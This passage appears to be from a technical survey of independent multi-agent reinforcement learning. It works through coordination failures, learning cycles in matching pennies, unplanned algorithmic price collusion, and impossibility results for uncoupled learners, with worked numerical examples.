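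$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{ Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b) \right\}$$

The table below shows a short run on the climbing game. Both agents explore, and their estimates start at −30, the lowest possible reward. As in matching pennies, the new value is the reward.

| Round | Row and column actions | Reward | Row agent's estimates for a, b, c | Column agent's estimates for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
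| 1 | c, c | 5 | −30, −30, 5 | −30, −30, 5 |
| 2 | a, b | −30 | −30, −30, 5 | −30, −30, 5 |
| 3 | b, c | 6 | −30, 6, 5 | −30, −30, 6 |
| 4 | b, b | 7 | −30, 7, 5 | −30, 7, 6 |
| 5 | a, a | 11 | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 7, 6 |
| 6 | a, b | −30 | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 7, 6 |

After round 5 both agents prefer a, and the −30 in round 6 does not change that. An agent also keeps its current policy until another action has a strictly higher estimate. In the penalty game, this keeps both agents on whichever of the two best joint actions they find first, which solves the Pareto-selection problem. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds an optimal joint policy when the game has no randomness and the agents can see the full state.

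Distributed Q-learning can fail when payoffs are random because it does not distinguish a lucky payoff from a reliably high one. Suppose the payoff for "both b" were 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7. The agents would eventually receive a 14, store it, and choose b from then on, even though the average payoff is still only 7. In Matignon and colleagues' experiments, distributed Q-learning succeeded in every trial of the original climbing game but in only 7% of trials when one of the payoffs was random.

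#### Hysteretic Q-learning

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, does not ignore bad news but responds to it more slowly. Write $y = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$ for the new evidence. The update uses two step sizes, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y & \text{if } y \ge Q(s,a) \\ (1-\beta)\,Q(s,a) + \beta\, y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

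Suppose both agents are playing a, and the row agent's estimates are 11 for a and 7 for b. The column agent then explores once by playing b, and both receive −30. If the row agent is an ordinary Q-learner with a step size of 0.1, its estimate for a drops to 6.9, so it switches to b. A hysteretic learner with $\beta = 0.01$ lowers the estimate only to 10.59 and keeps playing a.

The smaller step also changes how the agents rank their actions early in training. Against a random partner, the row agent's estimate for a levels off where the upward and downward steps balance:

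$$0.1\,(11 - Q) = 0.01\,(Q + 30) + 0.01\,(Q - 0)$$

For the row agent, this gives levels of 6.67 for a, 4.76 for b and 4.17 for c. For the column agent, the levels are 6.67 for a, 3.33 for b and 5.24 for c. Both agents therefore rank a first even before their partner has learned anything. This requires $\alpha$ to be more than about seven times $\beta$. Matignon and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.01, and their agents succeeded in every trial.

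Hysteretic learners overestimate actions with random rewards. At the same step sizes, the estimated value of an action that yields 14 or 0 with equal probability levels off at about 12.7, although its true average is 7. Hysteretic learners succeeded in 82% of trials when one reward was random and in none when all the rewards were random. The right $\beta$ also depends on how much the other agents explore. In a version of the penalty game with random rewards, hysteretic learners succeeded in 99% of trials with two agents, 14% with four and 56% with five.

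Matignon and colleagues also tested the methods on a pursuit task in which two predators had to catch a randomly moving prey together. Hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed Q-learners about 25. Ordinary Q-learners made the fewest, and their policies remained unstable. But when four predators had only a rough view of each other's positions, distributed Q-learners failed to coordinate, while ordinary Q-learners eventually began to improve quickly. Optimism hurt performance there because the agents' limited view made the results of their actions look random.

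#### Lenient learning

A lenient learner starts out optimistic and gradually becomes less so. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, argue that low rewards are weak evidence about an action early on, when partners act almost arbitrarily, and become more informative as partners' behavior settles.

The first test of the idea used an evolutionary algorithm in which each of two agents keeps a population of possible actions. The algorithm scores an action by pairing it with one or more of the partner's actions and keeping the best result. The rewards formed a wide peak with a maximum of 950 and a narrow peak with a maximum of 1,050. For the same total number of evaluations, the average final reward was 960 when each action was paired with one partner action and 1,042 when it was paired with ten. Starting with ten and later reducing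 the number to two gave 1,047, significantly more than any fixed number tested.

Wei and Luke developed a Q-learning version. Each action has a temperature $T(a)$, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses the action. The agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its current estimate. It learns from a lower reward only with probability

$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta\, T(a))}$$

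where $\theta$ controls how long the leniency lasts. With $\theta = 1$, the agent at first learns from about 2% of low rewards, and after choosing an action about 700 times, it learns from half of them. Eventually it learns from nearly all of them, and its estimates approach ordinary averages.

It is hard to decide how long an agent should be lenient. Wei and Luke tuned $\theta$ separately for each game, and for the climbing game they chose 10 million with fixed payoffs, 1,000 with some random payoffs and 10 with all payoffs random. At these settings, an agent starts learning from half of low rewards after about 3,900, 2,100 and 1,200 tries respectively. The best settings therefore made leniency shorter when payoffs were more random, but an independent learner does not know in advance how random the game is.

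Wei and Luke nevertheless consider their method easy to tune, because $\theta$ is usually the only setting that needs to change. They compared it with six others on twelve games, and it was in the top rank most often. Ordinary Q-learning came sixth out of seven on all three versions of the climbing game. No method completely solved the version in which all payoffs were random.

### Crowded grids

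Coordination depends less on the total number of agents than on how many affect each other at once. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 small actuators, each controlled by its own learner, that had to move an object to a target. At most 16 actuators could influence the object at any moment. After 300 trials, ordinary Q-learners needed about 20 steps to move the object there, compared with a minimum of three. Their policies were unstable, but they learned the task.

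Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of crowding. The agents moved on square grids with sides of 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells, and all had to reach the same goal. They occupied between 3.125% and 50% of the cells, which gave 19 combinations of size and density and between 2 and 288 agents. Each agent received its own reward, losing 0.005 per step and gaining 1 for reaching the goal. Training lasted up to 1,500 episodes, with 50 repetitions of each combination.

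Yamaguchi measured coordination by the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal. The other measure was meant to capture "kernel drift", the change over time in the transition probabilities that one agent faces as the others learn. Yamaguchi did not measure these probabilities directly but used the variance $v$ of the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between an agent's current estimate and the new evidence in a Q-learning update. The stability index is

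$$S = 1 - \frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest variance in any of the 19 combinations. A low $S$ is supposed to indicate strong drift.

Yamaguchi describes three phases:

- On small grids with few agents, learning was stable and the agents regularly reached the goal.
- In a fragile region between success and failure, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed. This happened, for example, with 18 agents on the 24-by-24 grid.
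- On larger or more crowded grids, the agents jammed or moved in a disorganized way, and almost no episode ended with all of them at the goal.

The decline in success with size and density is a useful result, but the evidence that drift caused it is weak. The variance of the temporal-difference error also depends on exploration, random outcomes and errors in the neural network's estimates. The main text describes stability as low on large grids, but the appendix reports that the variance there was small and often nearly flat, which would make $S$ high. The boundaries between phases also depend on percentiles of the results themselves, so some combinations would fall near a boundary whatever the agents did.

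The agents were also not fully independent, because they shared one neural network and one replay buffer (a store of past experience used for training). They could behave differently only because each agent's input included an identification number. When Yamaguchi removed these numbers, the variance stayed low, success no longer depended on density, and the three phases disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that differences between agents cause kernel drift. But removing the numbers only ensures that all agents follow the same policy at any given moment. That policy still changes during training, and so do the transition probabilities each agent faces.

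Yamaguchi did not run a test in which one agent learned while the others stayed frozen, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the other agents' learning and how much from the difficulty of getting through a crowd to a single cell.

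## Cycling and unplanned collusion when agents have different rewards

Agents that share one reward often settle on a poor outcome, but agents with different rewards may never settle, because what one of them learns can give another a reason to change. If they do settle, they may do so on behavior that none of them would learn against fixed opponents, such as charging high prices without having agreed to.

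### One full cycle of matching pennies

Suppose two independent Q-learners with a step size of 0.5 play matching pennies, where the matcher wins if the coins agree. For simplicity, neither player explores, so each always shows the side it estimates to have the higher value.

| Round | Matcher shows | Mismatcher shows | Winner | Matcher's new estimates (heads, tails) | Mismatcher's new estimates (heads, tails) |
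|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0 |
| 1 | heads | heads | matcher | 0.7, 0 | −0.4, 0 |
| 2 | heads | tails | mismatcher | −0.15, 0 | −0.4, 0.5 |
| 3 | tails | tails | matcher | −0.15, 0.5 | −0.4, −0.25 |
| 4 | tails | tails | matcher | −0.15, 0.75 | −0.4, −0.625 |
| 5 | tails | heads | mismatcher | −0.15, −0.125 | 0.3, −0.625 |
| 6 | tails | heads | mismatcher | −0.15, −0.563 | 0.65, −0.625 |

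In round 7 both players show heads again, as they did in round 1. The cycle never ends, because a winning player has no reason to switch and a losing player's estimate for its current side keeps falling until that player switches. Later cycles take longer because the estimate for the unused side has already fallen, so the loser needs more losses before that side looks better.

### Small steps and the replicator equation

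Chance and large steps make most runs harder to follow than this one, so theorists often study the limit in which the steps become very small. Suppose a learner stores its policy directly, as a probability $x_a$ for each action $a$, and rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. After playing $a$ and receiving $r$, the learner raises $x_a$ by $\alpha r (1 - x_a)$ and lowers the probability $x_b$ of every other action by $\alpha r x_b$. Let $f_a$ be the expected reward of action $a$ and $\bar f$ that of the whole policy. Averaged over the actions the learner might take, the expected change in $x_a$ is $\alpha x_a (f_a - \bar f)$.

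If $\alpha$ is tiny, the learner plays many rounds before its policy changes noticeably, and good and bad luck average out. Its policy then closely follows the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_a}{dt} = x_a\,(f_a - \bar f)$$

Biologists use the same equation for each type's share of a population, where types that reproduce faster than average become more common. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza credit Börgers and Sarin (1997) with connecting reinforcement learning to evolutionary game theory, and Tuyls, Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel (2005) with showing a similar link for Q-learners that choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value.

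In matching pennies, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher show heads. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, the equations are

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

Under these equations, the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ never changes. At the equilibrium, where both players show heads half the time, it equals 0.0625, its highest value. If the players start at $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the product stays at 0.04, so they circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

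Whether the agents keep cycling depends on how they explore. For the smoothly exploring Q-learners, the equation has an extra term that pulls the action probabilities toward equality, which makes the loops shrink in matching pennies. Q-learners that usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally pick one at random have no such term. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) studied these learners in two-player games with two actions each. They converged to a Nash equilibrium in many of the games but "flailed" endlessly in some.

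### Gradient ascent

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) shows which two-player, two-action games produce cycles when both players use gradient ascent. Each player repeatedly shifts its action probabilities in the direction that most increases its expected payoff. The players know both payoff tables and see each other's current probabilities, so they have far more information than independent learners.

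Let $r_{jk}$ be the row player's payoff when it plays action $j$ and the column player plays action $k$, and let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of playing action 1. The row player's gradient is

$$\frac{\partial V_r}{\partial p} = u\,q - (r_{22} - r_{12}), \qquad u = (r_{11} - r_{21}) - (r_{12} - r_{22})$$

The number $u$ measures how much more the row player gains from action 1 when the column player also plays action 1. The column player has a corresponding number $u'$. With very small steps, the outcome depends mainly on the product of the two:

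- If $uu'$ is positive or zero, the players converge to a Nash equilibrium.
- If $uu'$ is negative, one player wants to match and the other to mismatch. The players then circle on an ellipse if the point where both gradients are zero lies strictly inside the range of possible probabilities, unless they start exactly there. Otherwise they converge to an equilibrium.

Two players with the same reward have $u = u'$, so $uu'$ cannot be negative and they never cycle. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, $u' = -u$, and any elliptical path is a circle. In matching pennies, $u = 4$ and $u' = -4$. Players who start at $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$ pass through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning to their starting point. The matcher's expected payoff swings between −0.18 and 0.18 during the cycle.

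Over a full circle these gains and losses cancel, so the average payoff is zero, the same as at the equilibrium. Singh and colleagues proved that in every game of this size, the players' average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their strategies never converge. The theorem covers only average payoffs, so a designer who stopped training at the wrong moment could still be left with a player that loses 0.18 per round.

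Each step follows a straight line while the circle curves away, so the players drift outward, and larger steps make them drift farther on each loop. In matching pennies with a constant step size of 0.01, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 13% per loop until they reach the edge of the possible range. Singh and colleagues extended their theorem to finite steps that shrink over time, for example as $1/k^{2/3}$ at step $k$.

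### Win or learn fast

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proposed that a player should take large steps when losing and small ones when winning. They called this principle "win or learn fast" and proved that play converges in a restricted class of repeated matrix games when all players follow it.

Matching pennies shows why the principle works. As the players move from (0.8, 0.5) toward (0.5, 0.2), the matcher is losing and moving back toward its equilibrium probability of 0.5, while the mismatcher is winning and moving away from its own. In every quarter of the circle, the loser approaches its equilibrium probability and the winner moves away from its own, so slowing the winner reduces the overshoot.

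If the losing step is four times the winning step, the distance from equilibrium halves with each quarter turn. Starting from (0.8, 0.5), the players move through (0.5, 0.35), (0.425, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5375) to about (0.519, 0.5). One loop reduces the distance from 0.3 to less than 0.02.

To use the rule, a player must know whether it is winning. In matching pennies it can check whether its expected payoff is above zero, but in most games the benchmark depends on an equilibrium that an independent learner cannot calculate. A version for stochastic games instead compares the current policy with an average of the learner's past policies. *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) proved that this version is "rational", meaning that it learns a best response if the other players' policies settle. The paper's evidence that it converges when the others are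 also learning came from experiments.

### Planning for an equilibrium

Another approach is to build the equilibrium into the Q-learning update. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take its best action in the next state. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) instead assumed that all agents will play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their current value estimates. Their agents learn values for joint actions. To calculate the equilibrium, each agent also has to estimate the others' values, so it must observe their actions and rewards.

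Hu and Wellman proved that the method converges if the games defined by the estimates meet certain restrictions throughout learning. They also tested it in two grid games with two players, where the estimates violated those restrictions. The method still converged consistently in the first game, which has only one set of equilibrium values, but it sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three.

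After training, pairs of Nash Q-learners were more likely than pairs of ordinary Q-learners to follow a jointly optimal path. Both players also did better when only one of them used Nash Q-learning. Part of the ordinary learners' difficulty therefore came from how they modeled each other. But better-informed agents still don't know which of several equilibria to expect, which may explain the failures in the second game.

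### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In some of the games that Wunder and colleagues studied, Q-learners that never converged earned more on average than they would have in any Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. For example, two players might earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so a Q-learner facing any opponent with a fixed strategy would learn to defect.

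Banchio and Mantegazza showed that two Q-learners may nevertheless spend most of their time cooperating. Their learners have no way to reward or punish each other, because they keep one value per action and do not condition on past play. Suppose each takes its preferred action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. The expected rewards are then as follows:

| | Opponent prefers to cooperate | Opponent prefers to defect |
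|---|---|---|
| Reward for cooperating | 2.85 | 0.15 |
| Reward for defecting | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The agents can then go through this cycle:

1. While both prefer to cooperate, their estimates for cooperating stay near 2.85. They rarely try defecting, so their estimates for it rise only slowly toward 4.8.
2. One agent's estimate for defecting passes 2.85, and it starts to defect. The other now earns almost nothing by cooperating and soon defects too.
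3. Both now defect in most rounds, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly toward 1.2. They rarely cooperate, so their estimates for cooperating barely change.
4. Defecting soon looks worse than cooperating, and both go back to cooperating.

If the agents took very small steps and always switched together, they would prefer cooperation about 94% of the time. Agents that start with low estimates for cooperation can instead get stuck defecting.

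Banchio and Mantegazza call this mechanism "spontaneous coupling". The agents explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each agent's reward depends on both actions. Each agent ends up comparing the reward for mutual cooperation with the reward for mutual defection, which makes cooperation look better than it is.

This failure requires both agents to be learning, unlike the one in the climbing game, where turn-taking led to the same inferior result. It also requires each agent to update its two estimates at different speeds. If both estimates moved at the same speed, defecting would keep its advantage, because its expected reward is higher in both columns of the table. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that algorithms with uniform learning rates avoid these cycles and learn to play only undominated strategies, meaning ones that no alternative always beats. An agent can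 learn at uniform rates if it also learns what its unused action would have earned.

### Prices above the competitive level

Unplanned collusion matters for antitrust law because many sellers now let software set their prices. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues reported that simple, independent Q-learners trained together consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, defined as the Nash equilibrium price of a single round. When the researchers disturbed the settled prices, the algorithms responded with what looked like rewards and punishments. The researchers concluded that the algorithms were genuinely colluding, with each keeping its price high because the other had learned to punish price cuts.

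Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, disputes this explanation. Lambin replicated the experiment and then removed the algorithms' memory of past prices. Prices still ended up above the competitive level, even though the algorithms could no longer remember price cuts and so could not punish them. Lambin attributes the high prices to simultaneous experimentation. Each algorithm forms its first estimates while its rivals are also trying prices at random, and these estimates persist after the experimenting stops.

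A small example shows how this can work. Two firms with no costs compete for one customer per round, and each can charge any whole number from 1 to 6. The customer buys from the cheaper firm and tosses a coin if the prices are equal. While both firms choose prices at random, their estimates approach these averages:

| Price | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

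Both firms then stop exploring and charge 3, which has the highest estimate. Since they split the sales, each now earns only 1.5 on average, and their estimates for 3 gradually fall below 1.67, the estimate for 4. If both firms switch to 4 in the same round, they earn 2 each and stay there. Either firm could then earn 3 by cutting its price to 3, but neither tries because their estimates for 3 remain below 1.67. In equilibrium, both firms would charge 1 or both would charge 2.

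The firms reach the higher price only because they raise their prices together, since a firm that raised its price to 4 alone would sell nothing. If one firm kept exploring while the other's price stayed at 4, it would also learn that undercutting is profitable.

Lambin describes this theory as similar in spirit to Banchio and Mantegazza's, but it covers more general forms of demand. It also explains why algorithms may settle on one fixed combination of prices, as they did in 64% of Calvano and colleagues' simulations, instead of cycling. Banchio and Mantegazza applied their model to firms that compete on price and to advertisers bidding for keywords. The advertisers learned to divide the market, with each bidding only on the keywords most valuable to it.

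Calvano and colleagues have defended the distinction between genuine collusion and mistakes by poorly designed algorithms. In 2023 they argued that the high prices a rival group had found came from how its algorithms explored and from their overly optimistic starting estimates. Lambin's memoryless test is strong evidence that high prices do not require punishment. Algorithms with memory could still learn to punish as well, and this could help keep prices high, although Lambin argues that their apparent punishments are spurious too.

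Xu and Zhao (2024) add a theoretical reason to doubt that simple learners can sustain collusion indefinitely. They proved that in a general class of symmetric games, including the prisoner's dilemma and price competition, only strict Nash equilibria are stochastically stable. An outcome is stochastically stable if the agents keep spending a substantial share of their time there in the long run, even as random experimentation becomes very rare. The theorem does not limit how long customers might pay high prices before this long-run behavior sets in.

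The dispute over what causes the high prices affects what regulators should do. If algorithms learn to punish price cuts, a regulator could look for this by testing how they respond to one, as Calvano and colleagues proposed. If the high prices come from correlated errors, that test may miss the cause, and changing how the algorithms learn could work better. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the statistical link between the algorithms' errors disappears if a marketplace gives them enough feedback about the actions they did not take.

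### Taking turns

Learners can also fail to coordinate in ways that ordinary measures of fairness do not detect. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which $n$ agents race for a single prize. At each step, every agent either advances or waits, and the episode ends when at least one reaches the goal. An agent that arrives alone receives 100. If several but not all arrive together, each receives a smaller reward, and if all arrive together, nobody receives anything. The agents would share the prize fairly and without waste by taking turns.

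The main metric measures how closely the agents approach perfect rotation. It looks at every run of $n$ consecutive episodes and gives it the score

$$\left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2 \times \frac{\text{number of times an agent did not arrive}}{n(n-1)}$$

where $f$ is the number of different agents that reached the goal and $\tau$ is the total number of arrivals. The overall score is the average across all runs. Suppose that B wins the first of three episodes, C wins the second, and A and B tie in the third. All three agents reached the goal, with four arrivals in total, so the first factor is $(3/4)^2 = 0.5625$. Agents failed to arrive five times, compared with six under perfect rotation, so the score is $0.5625 \times 5/6 = 0.47$. Perfect rotation scores 1, and a single permanent winner scores $1/n^2$.

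Papadopoulos and colleagues trained independent Q-learners for anywhere from 1,000 episodes with two agents to about 385,000 with ten. The results below are for agents that could see who had won the previous episode and everyone's position.

| Agents | Q-learners | Random play | One permanent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 | 0.040 |
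| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 | 0.010 |

The Q-learners scored below random play at every group size. Their scores rose early in training, while they were exploring heavily, and fell as they explored less. A conventional fairness measure, the fewest solo wins by any winning agent divided by the most, was 0.992 with three agents. It was high because it counts total wins and ignores their order. In a check with three agents that saw only positions, a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates, scored 0.126, about the same as the tabular learners' 0.134.

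The results for agents that saw only positions are less informative about learning. Every episode starts from the same positions, so once these agents settle on fixed deterministic policies, every episode has the same outcome. Their score then cannot exceed $1/n^2$, which is below the random score at every group size tested. Papadopoulos and colleagues state that agents could represent rotation in both versions, but fixed deterministic policies can produce it only if the agents know who won last. The agents in the table knew this and could have learned a rule such as "B wins after A, and C wins after B".

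Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons why the agents did not take turns. An agent that gives way is rewarded only several episodes later, the agents cannot signal whose turn it is, and each faces opponents that are still changing. The experiments do not separate these causes. Nonstationarity may not be necessary for the failure, because a monopoly can be an equilibrium. With two agents, if one always advances, the other receives nothing whether it advances or waits, so it gains nothing by challenging the winner even when the winner's policy is fixed.

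## What can be guaranteed when every agent is learning

Two impossibility results limit what simultaneous learners can achieve, one about reaching a Nash equilibrium and the other about doing as well as the best policy in hindsight. Several algorithms are still proven to converge, because they apply only to certain games, coordinate the agents slightly, or aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### Nash equilibrium without knowing the others' rewards

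Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who continuously adjust their strategies in a one-state game. Let $x$ be the list of everyone's current strategies and $u_i$ player $i$'s payoff function. A learning rule is uncoupled if it has the form

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F_i(x;\, u_i)$$

so that player $i$'s adjustment does not depend on anyone else's payoffs. The player may still see the others' exact strategies, which an independent learner cannot. A result that rules out success for uncoupled learners with this much information is therefore bad news for independent learners too.

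Hart and Mas-Colell require the following of a successful rule:

- It reaches the Nash equilibrium from every starting point, in every game of a family whose members each have exactly one equilibrium.
- $F$ is smooth, meaning that small changes in the strategies change the adjustments gradually.
- The equilibrium is stable: after any small disturbance, the strategies return to it at an exponential rate.

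They proved that no uncoupled rule can do this for every family of games. For some games, no uncoupled rule works on both the game and all the games near it, however small the neighborhood.

One of their proofs uses a three-player version of matching pennies. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. A player who succeeds receives a payoff of 1. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

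1. Raise one of player 3's payoffs slightly, so that showing heads when player 1 shows tails pays 1.04. In the new equilibrium, player 1 shows heads about 51% of the time, and the other two still show heads half the time.
2. A successful rule must stop at this equilibrium, so player 1's adjustment there is zero.
3. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed. Since the rule is uncoupled, player 1's adjustment at the same strategies must also be zero in the original game. This holds for every nearby probability, not only 51%, so player 1 never corrects a small error of its own while the others are at 50%.
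4. The same is true of players 2 and 3. The matrix of derivatives of $F$ at the original equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability requires all of them to have negative real parts, which is a contradiction.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove their result without the assumption, made in earlier impossibility results, that players try to improve their payoffs. They conclude that the obstacle is instead each player's lack of information about the others' payoffs.

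The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness and memory. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, showed that if a game has an equilibrium without randomization, uncoupled players can reach one by experimenting at random and remembering the last two rounds. For example, each player could repeat its action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once everyone has played an equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes action again. But random search can be very slow. If three robots have 216 joint actions and only one is an equilibrium, they will need roughly 47,000 rounds to play it twice in a row, and ten robots with the same number of actions each would need more than $10^{15}$.

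Restricting the class of games also avoids the theorem. In fictitious play, each player responds to the frequencies of its opponent's past actions as if the opponent's strategy were fixed. That assumption is false when both players learn, but Ozdaglar and colleagues describe proofs that the players' beliefs still converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss) and in games with a shared payoff. One proof for zero-sum games studies a continuous-time version and tracks the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses. This total decreases to zero, at which point the players are by definition in equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley found a game outside these classes where fictitious play does not converge. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing a game belongs to a special class can supply the missing information about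 the opponent's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for instance, a player can work them out from its own.

In every game, uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which the players' actions may depend on a common signal. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore suggested, not entirely seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" stating that either the learning process or the equilibrium concept must include some coordination.

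### No regret, and compared with what

Many uncoupled algorithms aim for low regret instead of Nash equilibrium. In a one-state game, regret is how much more the best single action would have earned than the player did over the same rounds. Simple algorithms that gradually favor more successful actions keep total regret over $T$ rounds to about $\sqrt{T}$, even against an opponent that adapts, so average regret per round approaches zero as $T$ grows.

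If every player has low regret, their average joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint policies. A mediator draws a joint policy from it and gives each player its part, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and follow some other policy. A Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players randomize independently.

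Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether the same approach works in stochastic games. Agents play $T$ episodes of fixed length. Write $\pi^t$ for everyone's policies in episode $t$ and $V_i$ for agent $i$'s expected reward in an episode. Agent $i$'s regret is

$$\text{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{\sigma}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ V_i(\sigma, \pi^t_{-i}) - V_i(\pi^t) \right]$$

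The maximum is over all policies $\sigma$, including ones that use the history of the current episode. The other agents' policies stay as they were, so regret does not account for how their learning would have changed if agent $i$ had used $\sigma$.

The comparison becomes much more demanding when it includes policies that use history. In an example adapted from Foster and colleagues, each episode has two rounds. The learner earns 1/2 in the first round if its opponent shows heads, and 1/2 in the second if their coins match. The opponent shows heads in both rounds of half the episodes and tails in both rounds of the rest. A Markov policy, which ignores history, matches the second coin only half the time and earns an average of 1/2 per episode. A policy that chooses its second coin based on its first reward matches every time and earns an average of 3/4. A learner that averages 1/2 therefore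 has zero regret compared with Markov policies but an average regret of 1/4 per episode compared with all policies.

The opponent in this example uses only Markov policies, and history helps because those policies change between episodes. Co-learners change their policies in the same way. Foster and colleagues doubt that either comparison is definitively right, but the choice determines what is possible. They cite an algorithm by Erez and colleagues (2022) that keeps every agent's total regret to the order of $T^{3/4}$ compared with Markov policies, if all the agents use it. Compared with all policies, they proved the following:

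- With two players who use Markov policies, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that every player's average regret shrinks to zero. This assumes that PPAD, a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria, contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.
- With three players, the same is true even if they use history-dependent policies. The assumption is slightly stronger, because it also excludes efficient randomized algorithms for PPAD.
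- With $m$ players and an unknown game, any algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with $m$, where each query reveals the result of one joint action in one state. An episode supplies only a limited number of queries, so the number of episodes must grow exponentially too. This result needs no assumption about computational complexity.

The first two results hold even if the algorithm's designer knows the whole game. All three hold even if a central computer chooses everyone's policies, as long as the agents then randomize independently. The difficulty therefore does not come from nonstationarity or from agents' limited view of each other.

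The proof of the first result turns a low-regret algorithm into a method for finding Nash equilibria:

1. Take a one-state game whose equilibria are hard to find. Build a stochastic game in which the agents play it many times per episode, and let the state record their previous actions.
2. Suppose an algorithm produces $T$ joint policies with low regret for everyone. Choose one of them at random and play it for an episode.
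3. An agent that wants to deviate does not know which joint policy is in use, but it can form a good estimate from the first few actions. It can then play a best response for the rest of the episode.
4. Low regret means that even this deviation gains very little. At some step of some policy, the agents must therefore already be close to an equilibrium of the original game. Checking every step, state and policy will find it.

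The argument would fail if $T$ were exponentially large, because an episode would be too short to identify the policy. History-dependent policies also complicate the argument, because the other agents could punish the deviating agent later in the episode. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player, the "kibitzer", who earns rewards by suggesting profitable changes of action to the other two. Those two cannot punish the kibitzer, because it can always earn at least zero. The 2023 paper did not settle the case of two players with history-dependent policies.

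### Different speeds

Making some quantities change much more slowly than others can reduce nonstationarity, because the faster learner has time to adjust before the slower one changes much.

Matching pennies shows the effect. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher show heads, and let both use gradient ascent with exact gradients. When their step sizes are equal and tiny, they circle the equilibrium. Now give the matcher a step size of 0.001 and the mismatcher one of 0.1:

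$$p \leftarrow p + 0.001\,(4q - 2), \qquad q \leftarrow q - 0.1\,(4p - 2)$$

with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The players start at $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$.

| Update | Matcher's $p$ | Mismatcher's $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.260 |
| 5 | 0.795 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.605 | 0 |
| 153 | 0.499 | 0 |

After five updates, the mismatcher is playing its best response, always tails, while the matcher has barely moved. The matcher then loses steadily and lowers $p$ until it reaches 0.5. From then on, $p$ swings between about 0.45 and 0.55, where the matcher loses at most about 0.1 per round on average, even against a perfect opponent. But $q$ keeps swinging between 0 and 1, so the mismatcher's policy is often easy to exploit. The difference in speed brings only the slow player close to equilibrium. In this game, the size of the slow player's swings is inversely proportional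 to the square root of the ratio of the fast player's step size to the slow player's.

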